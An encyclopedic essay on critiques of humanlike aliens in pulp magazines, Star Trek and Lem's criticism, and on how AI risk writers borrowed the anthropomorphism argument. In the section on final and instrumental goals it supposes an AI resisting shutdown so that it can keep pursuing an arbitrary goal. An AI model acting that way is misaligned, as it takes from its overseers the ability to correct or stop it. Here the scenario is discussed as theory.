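# Critiques of humanlike aliens in science fiction and their use in arguments about AI risk

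## What it means to call an alien too human

Readers and critics of science fiction have complained since at least the 1930s that its aliens are people in disguise. The creatures may have tentacles or compound eyes, but they walk upright, lose their tempers and want what a human would want. The usual word for this is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, feelings or motives to something that is not human. From the 2000s onward, several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence made the same complaint, arguing that anyone who expects an advanced machine to be proud or resentful is repeating a mistake that magazine illustrators once made about Martians.

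Their stock example comes from the pulps, the cheap American fiction magazines of the early and middle twentieth century. Pulp covers often showed a bug-eyed monster, a menacing alien, carrying off a young woman in a torn dress. In *Mind Projection Fallacy*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the American AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why a giant insect with its own evolutionary history would desire a human woman. He notes that the aliens never went after men in torn shirts. He thinks the artist probably never considered the insect's point of view. The artist found the woman attractive, assumed attractiveness was a property she had, like height, and painted a monster that responded to it. Yudkowsky took the name of this error from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who used it for mistaking a property of one's own mind for a property of the thing observed.

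People can fall into the same habit when they imagine any unfamiliar mind, including an AI. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares give an example in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some people predict that AIs will turn on humanity out of anger at having worked hard without pay. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect advanced AI to be lethal, but they reject this argument because it assumes that an intelligent machine would have whatever produces vengefulness in human brains, and nobody has given a reason to think so.

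### Body, thought and motive

People who call an alien too human may be objecting to its body, the way it thinks or what it wants. They often treat these as one complaint, although an alien can be too human in one of these ways and not in another.

The easiest complaint to illustrate is that aliens have human bodies. The moon people in Georges Méliès's 1902 film have bulbous heads and lobster claws, but they stand upright on two legs. Television later added the rubber-forehead alien, which looks and behaves like a human apart from a small prosthetic. Science Focus, in *It Came from Beyond the Silver Screen!*, counts humanoids, insects and insect-like humans as the mainstay of a century of film aliens, and gives tight budgets as one cause. Because a human actor usually has to wear the costume, a humanlike body on screen is poor evidence of what anyone believed about life on other planets.

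Yudkowsky thinks an alien's shape matters much less than its mind. His essay *Humans in Funny Suits*, also on Read the Sequences, takes its title from a science fiction fandom term for an alien of any shape that has a human mind, usually one from the author's own culture. A being of pure crystal qualifies if she thinks like a suburban American of about the year 2000. One published example is Hal Clement's novel *Mission of Gravity* (1953), whose centipede-like Mesklinites live on a disc-shaped planet where gravity ranges from three times Earth's at the equator to nearly 700 times at the poles. Clement worked out the physical setting with great care, but his creatures "still think very much like humans", according to the entry *Aliens* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

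Human characters can also seem more alien than fictional aliens. Yudkowsky found the buttoned-up Americans of the film *Psycho* (1960) more foreign than most of the aliens he saw on screen, and he considers the humans in Jack Vance's novels stranger than other authors' aliens.

The bug-eyed monster is too human in its motive. A cover painting shows the creature's lust, which is one of the human drives, the motives typical of humans, along with anger, resentment, status-seeking and care for kin. The painting doesn't show how the creature reasons or whether it has a language.

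Giving an alien a motive that humans share is not automatically a mistake, however. Jim Endersby (2022), in his lecture *Aliens in Science Fiction*, retells a *Star Trek* episode of March 1967 in which an unknown creature kills workers in a mine. The creature, a Horta, has a silicon-based body and moves easily through rock. It is defending its eggs, which the miners have mistaken for mineral nodules and have been destroying. Humans protect their young, but so do many other animals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, lists protection of offspring among the motives that would not be very surprising in an intelligent alien, because evolution tends to produce them.

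By that standard, the monster on the magazine cover may have sexual desires, but its desire for a human woman needs explaining. Octavia Butler's novel *Dawn* (1987), which Endersby discusses at length, supplies the kind of explanation the covers lack. Butler's Oankali, whose bodies are covered in sensory tentacles, have an irresistible instinct to mix their genes with those of other species, and they find humans fascinating partners for that reason. They do want to breed with a human woman, but the objection to the covers does not apply to them because the desire follows from their biology.

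A machine and a person can also pursue the same goal by thinking in very different ways, so a humanlike choice is weak evidence of humanlike thinking. In February 1996 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a game to IBM's computer Deep Blue and described one of its pawn sacrifices as "a wonderful and extremely human move". Deep Blue had found the move by searching through vast numbers of possible continuations and scoring the results with a fairly simple formula. Both were trying to win, but the program's method was nothing like Kasparov's. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, the program also had no passion for chess and no wish to prove itself.

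### What an agent wants for its own sake

A creature can "want" something in two senses. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one it pursues because doing so helps with a further goal. Bostrom illustrates the difference with tax returns: people file them to stay out of trouble, and hardly anyone would say humans have a drive to fill in the forms.

Because of this distinction, a magazine cover of a monster seizing a woman isn't enough to show that the artist gave an insect a man's desires. The monster could be taking her hostage to exchange for a captured companion, and the painting could look exactly the same. A creature with almost any final goal, however strange, might take a hostage.

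The same ambiguity arises with machines. An AI that resisted shutdown would look as if it feared death. It might instead have a final goal remote from any human concern, such as Bostrom's example of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, and resist because it could not count while switched off. Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence. He claims that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying in existence. His orthogonality thesis adds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Both ideas draw on a picture of the space of possible minds in which human minds form one small cluster. When writers in this tradition call an imagined AI too human, they generally mean that its final goals are too human. They readily predict humanlike behaviour where it would be useful to almost any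 agent.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks this way of talking is itself too human. He accuses AI safety researchers of assuming, without examination, that every sufficiently capable problem-solving system will resemble an animal. Animals descend from creatures that each had a single body and viewpoint and had to survive to reproduce, whereas AI systems have no such ancestry. He considers even the standard model of a rational agent anthropomorphic, because its inventors meant it as an idealised model of human actors. If Drexler is right, a critic could remove the lust and resentment from an imagined AI and still leave it with a human feature, that of being a single agent with its own purposes.

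### A dull story, a bad hypothesis or a habit of mind

The complaint also changes with the purpose of whoever makes it. For a literary critic, a humanlike alien is a failure of invention that makes the story dull. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes portraying a mind that thinks in unhuman ways as one of the hardest tasks a writer in the genre can face. Making the alien obscure is not enough, and Yudkowsky excludes aliens who are conveniently incomprehensible and who, for mysterious reasons, do whatever the plot requires.

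The humanlike alien also has a respectable literary defence. Gene Roddenberry, the creator of *Star Trek*, said of the Horta that once the audience could understand it, "it wasn't just a monster – it was someone". He hoped that viewers who learned to feel for a Horta might also learn to feel for people of other colours and beliefs. An author with that aim needs an alien whose feelings the audience can recognise, but the alien's success on television is not evidence of what a real alien or machine would be like.

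A scientist can treat the same alien as a hypothesis and ask whether it is likely to be true. Yudkowsky argues against humanlike bodies in this way. A kangaroo resembles a human less than a chimpanzee does, a frog less than a kangaroo, and an insect less still, roughly in step with how long ago each lineage split from ours. A species that shares no ancestor with us should presumably differ from us even more than insects do. Biological evidence could count against this argument, for instance if unrelated lineages facing similar problems tend to evolve similar solutions. The relevant evidence is different for machines. Bostrom argues that an AI could have far less human motives than any space alien, since it need not have evolved. But today's most prominent AI systems are language models, which, unlike the aliens in the pulps, first learn to predict text written mostly by humans. Their developers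 then train them further to act as assistants or agents.

The complaint can also be psychological, treating the alien as a sign of how people imagine minds. Yudkowsky suspects that the mechanism is empathic inference, his term for predicting another mind by imagining oneself in its place. Nobody can model another brain one cell at a time, so people use their own brains as the model, which works tolerably well when the other brain is similar. Projection is the broader term for mistaking one's own fears, desires or ways of seeing for features of the world or of other minds. In *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, the philosopher Mike Dacey argues that people have a related habit of unconsciously interpreting animal behaviour as they would human behaviour. He expects this to cause many errors, though not in every case, and insists that only testing can show where they occur.

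Magazine covers cannot be used for that testing. Yudkowsky's explanations of them differ. In the older essay, the artist thinks only of the woman and her dress. In the supplement with Soares, the artist tries to see through the monster's eyes but, being human, sees a beautiful woman. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are guessing. The artist may also have had no opinion about insects and painted what sold. At least one reader, G. M. Aylesworth, wrote to *Thrilling Wonder Stories* in October 1939 in favor of bug-eyed monstrosities, and the further out the eyes bulged the better.

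The argument about AI doesn't need the literary complaint, but it needs the other two. If people imagine machines by consulting themselves, their expectations are unreliable but could still be right. Only evidence about how machines come to have goals could show that they are wrong. The psychological complaint is still needed because, if many people expect an intelligent machine to have humanlike motives, their agreement looks like a reason to believe it, unless they all reached that belief through the same habit.

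An AI that is unlike a human need not fit the opposite stereotype. Yudkowsky and Soares use "mechanomorphism" for the assumption that an AI must be a "mere machine", rigid and unable to understand what its operators meant. They find both this error and anthropomorphism in *The Matrix* (1999), where the machines are supposed to be cold and unemotional yet feel disgust at human emotion.

### From the pulps to 2025

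Calls for stranger aliens are about as old as science fiction magazines. Endersby traces the word "alien" in science fiction to a 1929 story by Jack Williamson, where it described a form of life "without any sympathy for mankind". But the May 1931 cover of *Astounding* carried what The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction regards as the archetypal bug-eyed monster, and imitations soon made it a cliché. In August 1939, *Thrilling Wonder Stories* printed a letter from Martin Alger announcing a mock society for the prevention of bug-eyed monsters on magazine covers, the earliest use of the phrase recorded in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. Alger objected on grounds of taste, asking for "more civilized covers". The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, whose *Solaris* (1961) follows scientists who fail to communicate with a sentient ocean, later made a more searching version of the complaint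 in his essays on American science fiction.

Yudkowsky applied the complaint to AI in 2001, when he analysed the likely differences between human and machine psychology in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He used the magazine-cover image of a monster and a woman in a torn dress in a 2008 chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and Bostrom quoted the passage in 2012 near the start of *The Superintelligent Will*. Yudkowsky and Soares used the covers again in the supplement to their 2025 book, where they argue that AI is likely to kill people through indifference while pursuing ends nobody intended. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) reject that conclusion but called the book the closest thing yet to a canonical case for AI doom. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes the worry about strange, inhuman drives seriously, but treats it as less alarming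 than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for systems of intermediate ability.

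## What magazine covers and television actually showed

Pulp covers of a monster menacing a half-dressed woman appeared mostly in the 1940s, on a handful of magazines. People often blame the covers of the early 1930s for this image. To check, G. W. Thomas (2016), in *How bug-eyed was my monster*, went through the 34 covers of *Astounding* from January 1930 to March 1933, when the Clayton chain owned the magazine and Hans Wessolowski painted every cover. Thomas counted creatures with oversized or compound eyes and found six bug-eyed monsters, or about one cover in six. Three date from 1930 and three from 1931, with none after that. Spaceships and machines were much more common, and gorillas appeared on three covers.

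Few women appeared on the covers after the first issue, which shows a hero punching a giant beetle while a woman in a fur dress looks on in surprise. The April 1930 cover shows a big-eyed monster attacking a one-eyed alien.

Thomas's count is one enthusiast's judgement, and it records the aliens' eyes, not any sign of lust. He left out a white alien with a large red spot because he didn't think the spot was an eye. The count also stops too early to settle anything about captive women, whom he associates mainly with later covers of *Thrilling Wonder Stories*. He lists a dozen monster covers from that magazine, dated between August 1936 and February 1948, and five from *Planet Stories*, but only as examples. The lists don't show how many covers had no monster, or how many of the monsters appeared with a woman.

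Some fans were tired of the monsters before women became common on the covers. Martin Alger announced his society against bug-eyed monsters in a letter to *Thrilling Wonder* in August 1939. The society parodied the initialled clubs of an earlier fan feud called the Staple War, according to Fancyclopedia's *Martin Alger*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces the archetypal monsters to Howard V. Brown's early covers for *Thrilling Wonder*. The magazine's June 1939 cover shows bulging, big-eyed aliens filming human captives in a zoo.

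The issue that printed Alger's letter had no space monster on its cover. MPorcius (2025), in *Thrilling Wonder Stories, Aug '39*, describes a cover painting of soldiers from several historical periods in a time machine, watching dinosaurs fight to the death. The painting didn't illustrate any story in the issue, and the magazine was running a contest for readers to write one for it.

### What the publishers were selling

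Earle K. Bergey, the artist most responsible for the image of the captive woman, painted his first cover for a fantastic fiction magazine that same month. Standard Magazines, which published *Startling Stories* and *Thrilling Wonder Stories*, brought in Bergey and another artist, Rudolph Belarski, to add overt sex appeal and attract young men browsing at newsstands, according to the entry *Bergey, Earle K* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Bergey painted 59 covers for *Thrilling Wonder* and 58 of the 99 for *Startling*. The encyclopedia's entry *Startling Stories* lists his usual subjects as a rugged hero, a desperate heroine in a metallic bikini or a state of undress, and a hideous alien.

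The June 1943 cover of *Startling* is fairly typical. Book Riot, which makes fun of it, points out a woman in a brass brassiere, a two-headed fish and a rescuer armed with what looks like a circular saw. The January 1950 cover, which Pierce Archive's *Startling Stories* (2021) offers as a print, shows a woman captured by a robot.

The robot doesn't fit well with Yudkowsky's guess that the artist assumed any creature would respond to a woman's attractiveness. An artist who assumed this might give desire to an insect or a fish, but a robot would be an odder choice. The captor seems interchangeable, while the woman and her danger appear on all the covers. Robert Lesser, a pulp art collector quoted by Gizmodo, explained their appeal by saying that the young man at the newsstand sees a beautiful girl in dire trouble, imagines saving her and imagines that she will be very grateful. On this account,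 the monster is there so the customer can imagine rescuing her from it, and the artist didn't need to consider what it wanted.

Pines's later decisions support the commercial explanation. Shortly before Bergey died in 1952, Pines changed the policy on covers, and spaceships replaced the brass brassieres on *Startling*. His magazines were losing ground to more upmarket rivals, and Congress was putting pressure on his paperback company, notably over Bergey's 1950 cover for a book about Helen of Troy.

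Young men were the target audience for the pulps. Hemmings agrees in *The Changing Role of Women in Science Fiction* that sensational images of women created a market for these magazines, but points out that women also read, wrote, edited and illustrated them. Margaret Brundage, for example, drew the best-known nudes on the covers of *Weird Tales* in the 1930s.

Alex Schomburg's cover for the January 1954 issue of *Future Science Fiction* shows an alien stalking a white woman wrapped in a towel. Science Fiction Ruminations (2012) identifies the alien's face as African American and reads the picture as an appeal to racist fears of sexual attack. If that is right, the threat needs no biological explanation, because the figure is a racial stereotype with an alien's body.

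Some covers broke the pattern. On the Winter 1941 cover of *Planet Stories*, a skimpily dressed woman beats the monster herself while her male companion slinks away, and the magazine's July 1952 cover shows a monster as a pet. The site Science Fiction Ruminations collected images of competent women in spacesuits, mostly from pulp covers, but it chose them because they were exceptions, so the collection doesn't show how common such images were.

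### Whether the covers matched the stories

The magazines usually tied the cover painting to a particular story. A note in *Thrilling Wonder Stories* for February 1940 connects Brown's cover to one of the hero's dream-adventures in Edmond Hamilton's "Doom Over Venus", and the contents page of *Startling Stories* for November 1942 credits Bergey with illustrating Ross Rocklynne's "The Day of the Cloud". These notes show which story each painting was meant to advertise, but they aren't evidence that any character in the story wore a brass brassiere.

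The covers and the fiction came to differ, at least in tone. Sam Merwin Jr. edited *Startling* from 1945 to 1951 and made it, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the second-best science fiction magazine of the period, behind *Astounding*. He printed Arthur C. Clarke's *Against the Fall of Night* in November 1948, in the middle of Bergey's run.

*Planet Stories* ran for 71 issues under Fiction House, a publisher that specialised in action. The encyclopedia's entry on the magazine calls its covers "garish in the extreme" and says the stories were often as melodramatic as their titles promised. But the magazine also published Ray Bradbury's Martian stories and Philip K. Dick's first science fiction story. PulpFest suggests that the sex on its covers helped turn "space opera", the term for adventure stories set in space, into an insult. Leigh Brackett, the magazine's most popular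 writer, defended such stories as the folk tales of science fiction.

Some stories did contain what the covers showed. Theodore Sturgeon's "The Incubi of Parallel X" (*Planet Stories*, September 1951) has aliens who kidnap women from Earth. Philip José Farmer's "The Lovers" (*Startling*, August 1952) has aliens who can reproduce only by mating with humans. Farmer gave his aliens a biological reason for their interest in humans, as Octavia Butler later did for the Oankali.

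Writers for these magazines also joked about the covers. Fredric Brown's novel *What Mad Universe* appeared in *Startling Stories* for September 1948, with a cover by Bergey illustrating it. Its hero, Keith Winton, is a pulp magazine editor who finds himself in another universe, where he is met by a woman wearing a green bra, brief trunks and boots. *What's with those skimpy spacesuits* (Lampkin, 2010) reprints their conversation. The woman explains that space girls dress this way. Winton says it reminds him of the covers of a magazine called *Surprising Stories*, and she asks why a magazine would print such pictures unless people really wore such things. He can't think of an answer, which is funny only if readers of *Startling* know there is one.

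A month later *Amazing Stories* printed Berkeley Livingston's "Death of a B.E.M.", about a writer and an artist who have to keep producing bug-eyed monsters for their job. The monsters also have their own planet, where they air their grievances. Two comic stories can't represent a whole industry, but they suggest that some people in it didn't take the monsters seriously.

In the mid-1940s Ray Palmer, the editor of *Amazing*, published Richard Shaver's accounts of the deros, sadistic dwarves who kidnap people, especially women, and torture them underground. Palmer told readers in an introduction that this was not fiction. Alexander reports in *Deros and the Ur-Abduction* that circulation rose from 135,000 to 185,000 and that the magazine received letters from people who said they had met deros, although Palmer may have written some of the letters himself. The owners, tired of being ridiculed,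 made him stop at the end of 1947.

A magazine cover painting is good evidence of what a publisher thought would make a young man stop at a newsstand. We can't learn from Bergey's paintings whether he expected to find lustful creatures on other planets, or had even considered the question. The objection that this art was never a prediction starts from this point.

### Why *Star Trek*'s aliens had human bodies

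Television had a constraint that Bergey did not, because actors had to play the aliens. Gene Roddenberry addressed this before he sold *Star Trek*. In his March 1964 pitch, the captain's orders confine landings to planets "approximating [E]arth-Mars conditions, life, and social orders". TVLine's *Star Trek's Elegant In-Universe Reason For Why Most Alien Races Are Humanoid* discusses this alongside an April 1966 memo by the producer Robert Justman, who had been worrying about the cost of bulky spacesuits and of rigging up actors to fly on planets without gravity. He proposed that scientists in the story had already mapped the regions likely to support life as we know it, and that the ship's main job was to visit civilisations "which we can relate to". He added that this would be extremely useful in finding new stories.

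Under Justman's rule, the *Enterprise* met humanlike aliens because its crew went looking for them, so the number of them in the series did not imply that most aliens are humanoid.

The make-up on *Star Trek* was simple. Spock had prosthetic ears, partly shaved eyebrows and a bowl haircut. The Romulans reused the Vulcan design, and the first Klingons were actors, most of them white, in false beards and dark make-up. Screen Rant's *Star Trek's Crazy (& Brilliant) Reason Why So Many Aliens Look Human* attributes the simple designs to limited effects and the show's struggle to attract viewers. Stranger designs had mixed results. Janos Prohaska, who created many of the show's effects, played the rock-dwelling Horta convincingly, though Screen Rant compares its appearance to burnt cheese. An alien animal in another episode was basically a small dog in a wig.

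In *Humanoids of Star Trek*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks adds that computer graphics in the 1960s weren't good enough to replace actors. An alien that needed only a voice could be any shape.

According to TV Tropes, a wiki on storytelling conventions, Roddenberry also avoided completely alien designs because he thought they would look ridiculous and make it much harder for the actor to act. The wiki cites an interview for this but doesn't identify it. It adds that audiences struggle to feel for a character whose eyes or mouth they can't see. That would be a problem even for a convincing insect made on a generous budget.

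Money also mattered. The *Star Trek* films, which cost far more than the television episodes, show much stranger creatures in the background of their Federation Council scenes. TV Tropes points out that those species never appear in the series, while the novels and animated episodes, which need no costumes, have a wider range of aliens. All of these are set in the same fictional galaxy, so the difference is unlikely to come from a theory about what lives there.

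The origin of the phrase "rubber-forehead alien" is harder to trace than that of "bug-eyed monster", for which there is Alger's letter. TV Tropes opens its entry on the term with lines about prosthetic foreheads from a 1990 They Might Be Giants song, but the song isn't about aliens and doesn't contain the phrase. Klingons had smooth foreheads in the 1960s and ridged ones in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which began in 1987. The label fits the later series much better, so it probably came into use after the ridges did.

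"The Chase", a 1993 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, explained why so many of the show's aliens look human. After his old archaeology teacher is killed while working on an ancient puzzle, Captain Picard takes up the search, competing with Klingons, Romulans and Cardassians. The rivals eventually pool what they have found, which leads them to a deserted planet and a recorded message from a humanoid people who lived billions of years ago. Finding themselves alone in the universe, these people had seeded their DNA across the galaxy so that others like them would follow. Humans, Klingons and Romulans therefore share an ancestor. The Klingons and Cardassians are disgusted, but the Romulan commander tells Picard that their peoples may have more in common than they knew.

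The explanation came 27 years after the series began, so it can't have guided the original designs. The writers also conceded part of the critics' case by offering it. If they had thought separate evolution was likely to produce humanoids repeatedly, as some biologists have argued, they would not have needed an ancient race to arrange it.

### Human minds on purpose

None of these production problems required the aliens to think like humans, and the makers had other reasons for giving them familiar motives. Fitzpatrick (2016), in *Why Aliens Are So Important to Star Trek*, traces those motives partly to Roddenberry's rule against conflict among the crew. Roddenberry believed that humans of the future would have outgrown their quarrels, so the writers used the aliens to supply the conflict that drama needs. A typical species had one dominant motive, such as conquest, wealth or the protection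 of offspring, where a human character would have had several.

Rick Berman, who ran the Star Trek franchise from Roddenberry's death in 1991 until 2005, said that aliens let the writers represent "all the different qualities of humanity", including avarice, and that the show could not have been made without this. Critics who call a greedy or warlike species a human in a funny suit are therefore describing what the writers intended.

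Television gave human emotions even to aliens without bodies. In "The Survivors", an episode of *The Next Generation*, an old man named Kevin Uxbridge turns out to be an all-powerful being called a Douwd. After attackers killed his human wife, he wiped out their entire species in a rage. Fitzpatrick calls the reaction perfectly human. Limits on budget and make-up don't explain why a being of unlimited power would grieve and take revenge as a human widower might.

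The most extreme case came from Roddenberry, whose pitch had asked for Earthlike social orders as well as Earthlike air. In his script for "The Omega Glory", broadcast in March 1968, the crew find two peoples at war, the Yangs and the Kohms. Kirk and Spock work out that the names correspond to "Yankees" and "Communists". The Yangs carry an American flag and hold sacred a garbled text that Kirk recognises as the preamble to the United States Constitution. In the story, the resemblance comes from parallel development, not from a visit from Earth. The budget may explain why these aliens look fully human, without even rubber foreheads, but it didn't require Roddenberry to give them the preamble.

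### Aliens as human races

In *Star Trek in the 1960s*, Daniel Bernardi (1997) argues that the show's aliens served as metaphors for human races, and that the series often reproduced the racial hierarchy it was meant to oppose. He draws on scripts, memos and network letters in Roddenberry's archive at the University of California, Los Angeles.

Bernardi's central example is Spock. The original proposal gave the alien science officer red skin and a forked tail. The broadcast character has green blood and is half human and half Vulcan, and in "Journey to Babel" (1967) his mother recalls a childhood in which neither side accepted him. Bernardi reads this as a story about mixed race. Some of the show's makers were open about using the genre this way. John Meredyth Lucas, who wrote, produced and directed episodes, recalled that they could do stories about civil rights or Vietnam by telling the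 network that the stories were set in a mythical future, which he admitted was a lie.

Using aliens to stand in for racial minorities also made it easier to remove the criticism of racism. Harlan Ellison's script for "The City on the Edge of Forever" (1967) sends Kirk and Spock to New York in the 1930s, where a bigot raging against foreigners stirs up a mob around Spock. Ellison's directions have Spock made up to look faintly Chinese. The broadcast version replaces the mob with a racial joke, in which Kirk tells a policeman that his friend is "obviously Chinese" and explains Spock's ears by saying that he caught his head in a mechanical rice picker as a child.

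Bernardi's documents are strong evidence of what the makers and the network intended, at least for the episodes he examines, but weaker evidence of what audiences understood. He says viewers were too varied to absorb a single message. Endersby objects that using another species to plead for tolerance implies that the people it represents are deeply and irreversibly different from everyone else, since species differ biologically in ways that human groups do not.

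Bernardi's longest case study, "The Paradise Syndrome" (1968), has real humans in the alien role. Kirk loses his memory among Native Americans whom a benevolent "super race" moved to another planet centuries earlier to preserve them. Roddenberry wanted them to have advanced a little since then, perhaps to the wheel or the crossbow, but not enough to spoil "the wonderful simplicity of life here". A research firm hired to check the script said the mixture of tribes and the feathered cloaks were wrong. The writers replaced one tribe and kept a cloak for Kirk's wedding.

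Roddenberry's memo about this episode is more direct evidence of a creator's beliefs than any cover or costume. He treated the kindly humanoid super race as a plot device, something the writers were saying "arbitrarily for purposes of this script". The super race, he explained, wanted to prevent stronger cultures from absorbing or destroying primitive ones. This had happened to the American Indians, he wrote, and "undoubtedly, the same sort of thing happens on other planets, too". He called it a law of progress. He was defending a script and may have put the point more firmly than he held it, but he seems to have assumed that history on other planets would follow the human pattern, even though he presented the humanoid aliens as an invention.

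## Lem's case against the aliens of American science fiction

Roddenberry assumed that strong cultures on other planets would absorb weak ones, as they had on Earth. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem objected to this sort of thinking. He believed writers had taken their star empires from colonial history and their monsters from zoology. He made the case in several essays of the late 1960s and 1970s, most fully in his afterword to a 1977 Polish edition of *Roadside Picnic*, a novel by the Soviet brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky. An English translation, "About the Strugatskys' Roadside Picnic", appeared in the journal *Science-Fiction Studies* in November 1983 and in Lem's essay collection *Microworlds* (1984).

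The essay concerns how a human being can describe a creature that certainly reasons and certainly isn't human, a problem every author of such stories faces. Theologians have a similar problem with God, and they solve it by asserting contradictions, for example that God knew humans would fall and yet made them free, and calling the result a mystery. A novelist can't do this, because aliens are material beings and readers don't have to accept an author's dogmas. The easiest way out is to give the alien a different body but a human mind, on the theory that Reason has only one form.

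### Why an invasion would never pay

Lem traces this solution to H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898). Wells's Martians are almost all head, as Wells guessed humans would one day be. They have a good reason to invade, since their planet is turning into a desert and Earth is fertile. Lem thought their culture was the weakest part of the novel. The Martians have machines and believe that might is right, and they are interested in humans only for their blood. He wondered whether Wells had unintentionally drawn a caricature of extreme rationalism. The abstract of his essay, in Science Fiction Studies' *Article Abstracts* (1983), more bluntly calls the Martians' motives recognisable caricatures of human thinking.

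Lem still admired *The War of the Worlds*. In his afterword to a 1974 Polish edition, he ranked it among the few novels that had outgrown a fantastic premise and become part of world literature. The afterword appeared in English as Lem (1990), *H. G. Wells's The War of the Worlds*.

Lem objected mainly to Wells's successors, who copied his monsters but left out the dying planet that drove the invasion. They tried to outdo Wells by making their invaders uglier and more powerful, and Lem argued that the added power made the stories worse. The inhabitants of a small desert world might covet Earth, but a civilisation with armies of starships has no need of it. He compared such an invasion to a superpower mobilising its armies to seize a grocery store, because the expedition would always cost more than the loot was worth.

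If the aliens can't profit by invading but the story still requires an invasion, they have to invade for pleasure, destroying for the sake of destroying and enslaving humanity for amusement. Lem concluded that science fiction writers had stopped forming hypotheses about other minds and were instead projecting their own fears and delusions onto the universe, creating what he called "a paranoid cosmos".

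Lem didn't think kindly aliens were an improvement. In some stories, especially popular during the Cold War, the aliens take away our free will to protect us. In others they hesitate before attacking, which gives humanity time to unite. Lem saw these plots as mechanical variations on the invasion story that still didn't explain why aliens would travel to Earth.

Lem gives no figures for the cost or the loot, and his claim that more powerful aliens would have less reason to come is questionable. Greater power makes Earth's goods less valuable to them, but it also makes the journey easier. In *Cosmology and Science Fiction* (1977), Lem complained that the genre had no civilisations able to control the energy of stars. Such a civilisation might need little effort to send a fleet to Earth. Aliens could also attack without wanting loot, to destroy a possible rival before it became dangerous. The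 Chinese novelist Liu Cixin built *The Dark Forest* (2008) on this motive. Lem's argument also depends on distance, so it doesn't apply to a machine that people build on Earth.

Lem's claim that the authors were projecting their fears is weaker still. Even if no sensible alien would invade, they may have written about invasions because an adventure writer needs a villain, just as the publishers of *Startling Stories* needed something to menace the woman on the cover. Lem quotes no letter or memo in which an American author says what he expects to find in space, so he has no evidence as direct as Roddenberry's memo about the law of progress.

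In the cosmology essay, Lem argues that science fiction's false universe grew up gradually, without anybody intending it, as each author committed only a small sin, such as adding one more version of time travel. This explanation doesn't depend on anyone's fears, and it fits the commercial history of the magazines better than a theory of shared paranoia does. It also explains how a genre could be full of humanlike aliens even if few of its writers believed in them.

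### A galaxy with one culture

Lem also asked why human cultures differ so much from one another when nearly all the cosmic cultures in science fiction are depressingly alike. He thought this was the most telling question that the invasion stories couldn't answer. The sameness he described is easier to check than a claim about authors' fears, since anyone can compare the alien societies in a set of novels with the human societies in an anthropology textbook.

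In his cosmology essay, Lem says that most fictional alien civilisations have about the technology that forecasters expected on Earth in 2000 or 2300, but nineteenth-century politics, with colonies and wars of conquest, and no intellectual culture. *Star Trek*'s single-motive species support him, at least on the politics and the lack of intellectual culture.

Lem blamed some of the sameness on convenient inventions. Faster-than-light ships cross the distances that would keep civilisations apart, and time travel lets characters undo whatever happens to them. He also included telepathy, which removes the barrier between cultures because a mind-reading alien can easily understand humans. Some aliens can take over a human body, which Lem recognised as the old story of possession by evil spirits.

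Lem also objected to the cruelty in these stories. He called it "a humanized cruelty", one that people can understand and could judge by their own ethics, whereas the real universe kills without intent. He added that humanising something doesn't make it humane, and gave the example of sexual murder, which humans commit and other animals don't. On that view, the lustful monster on a pulp cover is behaving like a human criminal rather than an animal. The one exception he named in this essay was Olaf Stapledon, the English author of cosmic histories in the 1930s, who worked alone and could still see the universe that astronomers described.

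Lem made a similar criticism of scientists. According to *Science Fiction as a Model for Probabilistic Worlds* (Barnouw, 1979), he thought that researchers listening for signals were looking for humanlike civilisations, and that this might be why they had heard nothing. He warned that when we do find reason elsewhere, it may differ so much from our own that we won't want to call it reason. He accepted that people have to start from human concepts because they have no others, but wanted them to treat those concepts as a working hypothesis and keep questioning them.

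### Dragons, witches and indifferent worlds

Lem thought the invaders of American science fiction were evil by assumption, like the dragons in fairy tales. Nobody asks why a dragon is bloodthirsty, or why a witch would rather eat children than chickens. Lem calls these axioms of the fairy tale, and a listener who disputes them has misunderstood what kind of story it is. Evil exists in a fairy tale so that good can defeat it, and it has to be powerful or the victory would seem too easy. In Lem's view, American science fiction writers had borrowed the axiom and presented the result as a story about the real universe.

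Some years earlier, Lem had drawn the underlying distinction in *On the Structural Analysis of Science Fiction* (1973), which sorted stories by how their worlds treat the people in them. In a fairy tale, physical events follow moral rules that favor the hero, so he can't die in a pointless accident. In myth, events work against him, and Oedipus will kill his father whatever he does. The real world neither favors nor opposes anyone. Science fiction claims to describe that world at other times and places, so its worlds must be neutral too, and its aliens shouldn't exist merely to be wicked or to be beaten. Lem made the same point by comparing people to flies. People swat flies but don't travel to the ends of the earth to do it, and aliens who thought of us as flies wouldn't travel that far to kill us.

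The 1973 essay also describes an easy way to invent strange creatures, which is to reverse a familiar pair of ideas. The aliens find the human body monstrous instead of beautiful, or are made of silicon instead of protein. In a story by Robert Sheckley, the smell of humans is poisonous to extraterrestrials and touching human skin gives them blisters. Lem called all such reversals primitive. By this standard, *Star Trek*'s Horta is an ordinary alien, because she is made of silicon but defends her eggs as an animal on Earth might. Lem preferred stories that altered something more basic, and he praised the idea in Samuel Delany's *Babel-17* that a language could enslave the people who speak it.

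Lem called science fiction stories with no bearing on any real problem "empty games", and estimated that 90 to 98 percent of them were very primitive. He didn't say how he arrived at the figure, which is best read as an expression of disgust.

Lem had often heard science fiction defended as mere entertainment, and he answered by comparing it with detective stories. Nobody blames Agatha Christie for not telling the truth about murder, he reasoned, because readers who want that can turn to Dostoevsky. Lem (1975), in *Philip K. Dick*, argued that science fiction had no equivalent of Dostoevsky, yet was presented as an exploration of the future of civilisation. When critics attacked its ideas, its defenders said it was harmless fun, then went back to calling it prophetic once the critics had gone.

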